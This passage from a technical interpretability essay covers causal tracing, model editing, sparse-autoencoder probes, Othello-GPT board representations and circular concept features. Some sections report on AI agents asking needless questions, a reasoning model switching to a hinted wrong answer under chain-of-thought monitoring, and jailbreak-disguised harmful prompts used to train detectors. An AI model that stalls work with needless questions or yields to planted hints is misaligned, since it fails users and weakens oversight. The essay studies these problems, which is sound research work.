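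Causal tracing and editing can point to different layers even when a single layer stores the fact, as a toy network shows. Suppose four layers add to the residual stream and the answer depends only on their sum. Only layer 2 stores the Space Needle's location, and it adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle". Restoring layer 2 in a corrupted run recovers the fact and restoring any other layer does nothing, so tracing peaks only at layer 2. But editing works equally well at all four layers, because making any one of them add 6 to the logit for "Paris" changes the answer.

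If each layer instead contributed 0.75 to "Seattle", tracing would show the same effect in every layer, and the same edit would still work in any of them. Because the edit works whether recall is local or spread out, its success can't show whether recall is local in this network.

The layers of a real transformer are not fully interchangeable. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture partly on earlier evidence that swapping layers does little harm, but Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so they find it surprising that ROME works at so many layers. A likely reason is that ROME trains v separately for whichever layer the researcher chooses, so gradient descent can find a value that suits the layers after it. Distributed alignment search can similarly succeed at sites the network barely uses.

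This would also explain why Fact Forcing helped so little. It uses the same prompt and goal as causal tracing, but tracing restores an activation that the network produced, while the edit installs a trained one. Even Fact Erasure doesn't have to remove the stored fact, because the edit can add a new signal that works against the right answer.

The mismatch contradicts the assumption that the best place to overwrite a fact is where the model recalls it. This conclusion is firm for the models and editing methods that Hase and colleagues tested, but the mismatch does not provide comparable evidence against locality.

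Tracing itself provides separate evidence that recall is not confined to one layer. Park and Jo restored ten MLP layers at a time because restoring one has little effect. In GPT-J, tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. The broader claim that early-to-middle MLPs recall facts while processing the subject has held up better. It applies to the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream as well as to the left-to-right models Park and Jo paired with them, although the peaks are weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

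The same separation between finding a site and editing it appears for behaviour. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied AI agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. In each of five model families, they found a layer where shifting the activation along one direction turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions. They then fine-tuned the weights of either a band of layers around that one or the whole network.

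Qwen was the only model family in which editing just the band of layers met all the criteria on every run. In two other families, the models also stopped asking many or all of the questions they should have asked. Outside Qwen, fine-tuning all layers passed in nine of ten runs. Zavattari and colleagues set two rules in advance to predict where the narrower edit would work, and both failed.

Their result fits the second reading, but the sites are less certain than they seem from the 72–100% rates, because reaching those rates required pushing activations well past the average for cases where the model acted. Moving activations only to that average changed 12–20% of decisions in four families and 75% in the fifth.

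### One edge in one task, several in another

Ablating candidate components tests locality more directly. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* for two versions of a synthetic task, Q8 and D8. In both, a sequence of moves changes a state, and one part of the state, a hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves. The versions differ only in how moves update the hidden bit.

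They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out the state after every move. They then changed the layer 12 activation at the hidden bit's token to represent the opposite value, without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of Q8 cases and 91% of D8 cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

Shih and colleagues removed 38 candidate components one at a time to find how the edit reached the next answer. Most were attention edges, which connect one token to another in a given layer. After each removal, they scored how often the model followed the edited state minus how often it followed the original. In Q8, removing one attention edge in layer 22 lowered this score by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035. Removing a matched edge from the visible part of the state left the score at 0.59.

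In D8, the same edge was the most important, but removing it reduced the effect by only 24%. Removing four edges together reduced it by 68.7%, more than the sum of the reductions from removing each one alone, so the edges seem to compensate for one another.

The hidden bit was compact in both versions, since an edit along one direction in Q8 or two in D8 had the full effect. A variable can thus occupy very few dimensions while the computation that uses it is spread over several layers. Researchers have to measure how concentrated a mechanism is for each task, even when the architecture and training method are the same. Shih and colleagues confirmed both routes on new test data but did not look for them in their second model family, so the difference between Q8 and D8 could also be specific to these trained models.

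Q8 also supports the second reading of the editing results. Removing components showed that the effect is local, passing almost entirely through one edge in layer 22, yet the successful edit was made ten layers earlier and at a different kind of site. The edit worked because that edge carries forward what the edit wrote.

Failing to find a compact site is much weaker evidence than the D8 result. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was wrong. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the note and switched to the professor's answer with it. Another language model, acting as a monitor, correctly identified whether the answer had changed in all 22 cases of a balanced test.

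Li and colleagues ran seven patching tests and found no compact site responsible for the switch. They copied activations from runs without the note into runs with it, and compared how far this restored the right answer in changed and unchanged cases. A search over layers and tokens found one promising set of sites, but its advantage disappeared when they patched the sites together and when they tested them on held-out cases.

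The monitor's success doesn't conflict with this, because the monitor had the answer key, and a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. Li and colleagues say the patching results could mean either that the mechanism is spread out or that the tests missed it. The search covered six layers and only the last 24 tokens before the answer. By then, the model had written out its reasoning, so the note's influence may already have passed into the text and reached the answer by many routes. The score is also hard to compare between groups, because it divides by the note's effect on the answer, which varies by case, and cuts off values outside 0 to 1.

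To show that locality is the broken assumption here, researchers would need a result like the one in D8, where a fixed set of components accounts for most of the effect on new cases but no single component does.

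## Harmful intent found by a probe and missed by dictionary features

A concept can be hard to locate among the features of a dictionary. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the whole activation detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompts absent from the probe's training data. Probes limited to one or a few sparse autoencoder features did worse.

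### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose this task because they expected a probe on a few SAE features to work better than a dense probe on new kinds of data. A dense probe puts a weight on every coordinate of the activation, so it can pick up any pattern that separates the training classes, including accidental ones. A probe on a few features can pick up fewer of these patterns.

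The probes had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refused. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks, mostly role-play scenarios. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to count the words in the text.

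The shifted test set came from different sources and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. It used two jailbreaks and two harmless transformations that did not appear in training. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted set 3,850. All the probes read activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model, where results were most reliable.

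| What the probe could use | Familiar prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC above 0.999 |
| SAE reconstruction | About 0.001–0.002 lower | 0.039–0.048 lower |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the whole activation |
| One feature | Could not fit the training set | Worse than the whole activation |

Smith and colleagues report that fitting the training set took about 20 features, although five closed most of the gap. The drop for the reconstruction was only 0.048, but it means that the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from under 0.1% to about 5%.

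One possible cause was that the original SAEs had not been trained on the model's replies in conversations. Fine-tuning them on such replies closed about half the gap between the sparse probes and the dense one. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better, and adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. A lack of relevant training data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though Smith and colleagues warn that their comparison may be too noisy to detect small improvements.

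### Locating the loss with four probes

A researcher can narrow down where a concept went missing by training separate probes on the activation h, the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, the error e = h − ĥ and a few SAE features. Each probe is then tested on both familiar and shifted data. In the table, a shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

| Whole activation | Reconstruction | Error | A few features | Likely explanation |
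|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Good | Poor | The SAE left information about the concept in the error |
| Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | The probe needs the reconstruction and the error together |
| Good | Good | Either | Poor until the probe can use many features | The information is spread over many features |
| Good | Good | Either | Good on familiar data, poor on shifted data | The chosen features follow a shortcut or are too narrow |
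| Good on familiar data, poor on shifted data | Either | Either | Either | The probe on the whole activation relies on a shortcut |

The error can matter even if it carries no information about the concept by itself. In the earlier example, the activation is (s + n, n/3), where s is +1 or −1, and the probe uses the second coordinate to cancel the noise n. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the first coordinate and leaves the second in the error. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the training data, a probe on the reconstruction has an AUROC of almost exactly 1. If the standard deviation rises to 0.85 on shifted data, the AUROC falls to 0.95. The probe on the whole activation still separates the two classes perfectly, while a probe on the error alone is at chance.

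These numbers are close to those for Gemma, so the drop on shifted prompts doesn't prove that the SAE discarded harmful intent itself. It may have discarded something the probe needed in order to ignore an irrelevant difference between prompts. A probe on the error would help distinguish these possibilities, but Smith and colleagues report only the other three probes.

Their results still point to two separate faults. On familiar prompts, the reconstruction lost almost nothing, yet no single feature was enough, so the information must have been spread over several features. On shifted prompts, the reconstruction itself lost useful information. Fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly with the first fault, since it closed half the gap for sparse probes but reduced the reconstruction's loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039.

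### Is harmful intent a unit in the model?

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations of their own:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may have learned the basic concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
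- The dictionary may represent shortcuts as well as it represents the real signal, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the signal.

They suspect a mixture of these explanations. The first might mean that the SAE is working as intended, while distorted or missing features would call for better SAEs. If shortcuts were the main problem, researchers could remove the misleading features, but Smith and colleagues had already removed some shortcuts from the data.

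In an exchange about the study, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a complete and accurate dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better. He said the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that a large gap is still evidence against SAEs, because safety researchers need to detect harmful intent. He accepted that the gap could arise either because the SAEs are poor or because the model has no true concept of harmful intent.

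Marks is right that the result doesn't show whether the dictionary matches the model's own units. A dense probe can add up evidence of violence, deception and danger and generalise well, even if the model never combines them into a single concept. Nanda's point about usefulness holds whichever explanation is correct.

A commenter on the study suggested that a better test would be to use the features to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse, because this avoids judging the features by a human definition. The model's concept may differ slightly from the one in the benchmark's labels, and an SAE that found the model's version would then score lower.

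### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could be a concept that dictionary features happen to capture unusually badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising basketball players to judging grammar. Their main results also come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, would improve performance. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured it on test data, first without SAE probes and then with them. When SAE probes were available, they chose one on 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

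On eight tasks with shifted test data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. To test whether shortcuts were the cause, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance to the task, then discarded the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks examined. These gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift, so shortcuts were probably not the main cause.

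The features themselves were too narrow. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. It responded less to the phrase in each of 15 other languages than in English, and not at all in French. The feature did detect mentions of living rooms, so it wasn't following a shortcut in the usual sense, but it missed some ways of mentioning them. A similar feature for harmful requests might respond to some styles of request and miss others.

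An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology task. Its probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the values at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also tried highest values, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from all tokens, using learned attention weights. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more of the prompt rather than from the dictionary.

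### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error would be a minor problem if it were random noise, but much of it is systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation. They write

e = Bh + r

where r is the part that no linear map predicts. Depending on the SAE, Bh explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A linear prediction of the error's squared length was more accurate still, explaining 70–95% of the variance for most SAEs. Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

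At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linearly predictable part, Bh, shrank as dictionaries grew, while r stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. Engels and colleagues infer that Bh contains features the SAE has not yet learned and that r mostly does not. A larger dictionary might therefore recover a concept from Bh but not from r. Restoring either part reduced the damage from inserting the reconstruction, roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts affect the model.

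This result makes a probe on the error harder to interpret, because Bh is a linear transformation of the activation and can contain a weak copy of everything in h. If B is invertible and r is small, a linear probe on the error can do as well as one on the whole activation, even for concepts that the SAE reconstructs properly. So a researcher should also measure how much of the original probe's score, w·h, comes from the reconstruction (w·ĥ) and how much from the error (w·e), as Tiwari and colleagues did for their cheating probe.

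Engels and colleagues also describe a finding by Wes Gurnee that made the error look worse. Inserting an SAE's reconstruction into a model increased its prediction loss more than a random change of the same size did. Other researchers later compared the reconstruction with a change in the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference disappeared. A random direction is a weak standard because the model may hardly respond to it. The error does harm the model's predictions, but there is little evidence that it harms them more than a natural change of the same size.

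The usual measure of reconstruction quality can hide how much is missing. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values, so most of the variance lies along one direction. An SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and neglecting the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that if this direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then

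unexplained share outside the direction ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The problem is milder in Gemma 2 9B, where the main direction accounted for 70% of the variance in the middle layer (w₁ = 0.70). A reported error of 5% there would still mean that about 17% of the variance outside the main direction was unexplained.

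### Missing and merged features

A concept can be missing because the SAE's dictionary is too small. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, took features from a larger SAE and added them one at a time to a smaller one. An added feature improves the reconstruction if it carries new information, and worsens it if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the information is then counted twice. In GPT-2 small, features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed the information they carry.

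A larger dictionary may lack features that a smaller one has. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one of them for a blue square. The penalty on active features favours the second solution, although it has no separate feature for blue.

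Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A large dictionary could similarly replace a general feature for harmful intent with separate features for particular kinds of harmful request. A single-feature probe would then fail even though the dictionary contained all the information.

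Dictionary size probably isn't the main reason SAE probes did poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that size had relatively little effect on average accuracy. Probes did better when they used more features, or when the SAE had more active features per token.

There is also little reason to think curvature caused the SAEs' failure to detect harmful intent. SAEs can miss concepts that a model stores along a curve, but a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly.

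### Nearly random dictionaries with good scores

If a few features had matched the probe, this would have been only weak evidence that the dictionary contained the model's own concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose dictionary directions had to stay close to random starting directions, with a cosine of at least 0.8. They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

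| Test | Directions kept near random | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well a language model can describe the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of sparse probes | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE whose directions stay "near random" can still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that start. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the SAEs explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and scores on the fact-changing test fell to about 0.6. But frozen dictionaries came close to ordinary ones on sparse probing. With tens of thousands of features available, some will match almost any concept by chance.

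Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%. The missing directions were mostly rare. Explicitly harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary training text too, so an SAE could plausibly miss features related to harmful intent for the same reason.

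They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several of these tests directly by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Each SAE had room for only 4,096, so he could include both concepts that the dictionary covered and ones that it didn't.

Sparse probing was among the better tests. On combinations of covered and uncovered features, the accuracy of 16-feature probes had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how closely the dictionary matched the true directions. On single features outside the dictionary, where the correlation should be low, it was only 0.19. But the test did not distinguish good SAEs from better ones on single covered features, where nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 although their match to the true directions ranged from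 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other benchmarks did much worse. One measures whether ablating selected features removes a bias from a classifier, and the other measures whether it damages one classifier without damaging related ones. With 500 features ablated, real SAEs scored lower on both as training continued. At its standard setting, the bias benchmark also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

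The sparse probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable test Chanin examined, so a faulty benchmark is unlikely to explain their negative results. Even this test was poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design, so the lack of a clear difference between Smith and colleagues' fine-tuning methods is weak evidence that they work equally well.

### Using a dictionary to discover concepts

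After their experiments and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, though they kept SAEs as one of their tools. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply that the negative results concern tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting harmful intent. SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might want to know which properties of a headline attract readers, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A dictionary supplies a list of candidate concepts, whereas a probe needs labels for each one.

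Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. It does contain less, but that doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will do worse. Suppose an activation is a single number x, equal to −1, 0 or 1, and the concept is present whenever x isn't 0. No linear probe on x can separate the cases. A linear probe on the SAE features max(0, x) and max(0, −x) can, because their sum is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. So researchers had to run the comparison to learn that SAE probes do worse.

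The DeepMind study provides some support for using SAEs to discover things. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences. The dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the SAE contributed to its near-perfect score.

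Simpler methods sometimes lead to the same discovery. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two classes by responding to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers found the same flaw with logistic regression by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most.

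A feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The disagreement exposed a fault in the labels rather than in either method, although logistic regression also identified many of the wrong labels.

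Missing features matter even when an auditor is using a dictionary to look for unknown concepts. Reading through the dictionary may reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for, but the auditor will probably miss a concept that lies in the reconstruction error or is spread over 20 features with other names. If the auditor finds no feature for harmful intent, that is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it, as the dense probe on Gemma shows.

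## Othello board states and the shape of a concept

The linear probe was the method that worked for harmful intent, but it at first failed on a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried to read the position of the discs from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, while nonlinear probes got fewer than 2% wrong. Linear probes worked almost perfectly once researchers changed the labels, although the original results had suggested that the assumption of linearity was wrong.

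### A board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, so it never received the rules or a picture of the board.

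On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, which memorising games can't explain. Another version, trained on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal top predictions 0.02% of the time.

The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. In every layer, linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. On the random network, these probes got about 25% wrong, so they weren't simply working out the board from the list of moves.

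Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

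### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda suspected that these methods were too powerful, since gradient descent can push a network far from how it normally works. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes starting with activation patching and noticing neurons that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the opposite colours on even-numbered ones. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so the neuron could be tracking which discs belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of their colours.

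In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this idea on the same network. They relabelled the current player's discs as "mine" and the opponent's as "yours".

| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
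| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would score about 75%. The linear probe scored no better than this, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about colour.

Linear edits also worked. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, without using gradient descent. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear edits. When they erased a disc, linear edits left 0.02 errors per position, compared with 0.11 for nonlinear edits.

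The network also has ways to find legal moves without using the complete board. In the second half of the game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could, possibly because simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in that half of the game.

### Why black is not a direction when mine is

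A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and on whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1.

| Player to move | Disc | t | m | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
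| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for "black" computes am + bt + c, which must be positive for both black discs and negative for both white ones. The two black scores add up to 2c, so c must be positive, but the two white scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights works. This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of something a linear classifier can't learn.

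One hidden layer is enough to solve it. The score max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) − 1 is +1 for both black discs and −1 for both white ones. Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probe did something similar by reading two linear features and combining them.

The explanation also predicts that a linear probe will work when t is fixed, because "black" is then the same as m or −m. Nanda found that linear probes trained only on odd or only on even moves were nearly perfect. They also transferred reasonably well to the other moves once he reversed their outputs.

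### The wrong diagnosis of a real conflict

The two probes did conflict, and the measurements have held up. Nanda and colleagues also found that linear probes couldn't recover the black and white labels. But it was a mistake to infer that the network has no linear representation of the board. That inference depended on the false assumption that the researchers' labels matched the variables the network uses.

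The successful edits by Li and colleagues were good evidence that the network uses the board, but they couldn't have exposed the mistake about which labels it uses. The player to move is fixed in any given position, so changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing its owner.

The random-network control failed to reveal the mistake for a different reason. It showed that the nonlinear probe couldn't compute the whole board on its own. But a random network has no usable feature for "mine", so the control couldn't show whether the probe performed one last step on features the trained network had already computed.

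"Mine" and "black" could be seen as two descriptions of the same representation. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem with an example from physics. If a neuron's value is the square of a distance, it represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly. Which of these is the natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

For Othello-GPT, though, the evidence for "mine" and "yours" goes beyond the probes' accuracy. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. The rules also treat both players alike, so a network that works with "mine" and "yours" can use the same computation for both.

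The diagnosis is firm for this network because changing only the labels raised the accuracy of the same kind of probe from 75% to 99.6%. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds, even in a version of the network with only one layer.

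### Concepts that need more than one direction

Relabelling doesn't always reduce a concept to a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They found the circles by grouping similar SAE dictionary directions and looking at what each group reconstructed.

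A feature is called irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature because they can vary independently, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle form an irreducible one because each restricts the other.

Suppose day d sits at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7), with Monday as day 0. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Another direction could give all seven days different values, but placing every day next to both of its neighbours takes two directions.

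A circle like this contradicts only the stronger form of linearity, in which every concept has one direction. The days still lie in a plane, which is a linear subspace. A straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the other six, so a linear probe can recognise each day separately, and seven successful probes would not show that the days form a circle.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. They took this as evidence that the circle is the basic unit of the computation.

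The edit shows that the circle encodes the day, but not that the model does arithmetic by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They came to this through another conflict between a probe and a patch. DAS could change the answer almost perfectly at the last token after layer 18. But probes that looked for a circle of months or days at that token didn't reliably find one until layers 22–25. Someone who trusted the probes would have concluded that the answer wasn't there yet.

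As with Othello, the labels were wrong, because at layer 18 the model stores the sum before converting it to a month. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The sums 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September.

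Probes trained on ordinary addition found circles at this layer too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Pushing activations along these circles also changed the answers about days and months. The push had to be ten times the usual radius, so the circles may not be the only thing that later layers use.

Even when a model's representations of the days of the week form a circle, the space between the days may mean nothing. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly closer to Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

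Gupta and colleagues also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model represents time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

Steering at different layers gave conflicting results. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle of days near the end of the network, the output changed smoothly. When they did the same at layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. A late edit passes almost directly into the output, so smoothness there is weak evidence of a continuous representation. The steps are also imperfect evidence of seven separate states, because the day-name tokens account for much of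 the pattern. Days are already discrete, so concepts such as colour may behave differently.

### Dictionaries that assume a shape

A researcher can read the assumption in a probe's labels, but the similar assumptions in an SAE's design are harder to see. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the rule that decides when a feature is active.

In a standard SAE, feature i is active when w_i·h + b_i is above zero, so h must lie on one side of a flat boundary. A single feature can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose ordinary text has the value 0 along some direction, mild criticism 1 and harsh criticism 3. One feature can respond to harsh criticism alone, or to both kinds, but not to mild criticism alone.

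Another common design, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features for each input. Because the features compete, TopK can separate some concepts that a flat boundary can't, if those concepts point in different directions. But it uses the same number of features for every input, which doesn't suit a model that stores some concepts along one direction and others in a plane or a larger subspace.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these designs on artificial data and on activations from real models. Each design missed concepts that didn't fit its assumptions. A new design that allowed for both kinds of concept found some that the others missed.

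Curved concepts cause a further problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface. The SAE can use a small group of features that together span the whole shape and are all active at every point on it. Or it can cover the shape with many local features, so that one responds to Monday, another to Tuesday and so on.

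In practice SAEs mixed the two, learning many redundant features, some local and some broad. On artificial activations built from known shapes, a compact group of features captured each shape best when about four features were active at a time. With fewer, the SAE scattered the shape across unrelated groups of features, and with many more, redundant features blurred it. Low reconstruction error doesn't show which of these happened, because an SAE can scatter a shape and still reconstruct it accurately.

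Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from reading features one at a time rather than from a failure of the SAEs themselves. This plausibly explains why steering with a single feature is often unreliable, since a local feature pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that steering with a whole group of features works in cases where single features failed.

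Engels and colleagues grouped features that had similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this can miss curved concepts. They instead looked for sets of features that were active together either more or less often than chance would predict.

### What happens without linearity

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* why letting DAS search over every shape a concept could have doesn't work. They allowed any reversible function in place of its rotation and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such function perfectly aligns any network that solves a task with any algorithm for the same task.

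Two of the assumptions matter most. In each layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough function can then identify the input from its activation and assign the algorithm's variables their correct values. After a patch, it can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the function itself can carry out the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers and that the network solves the task.

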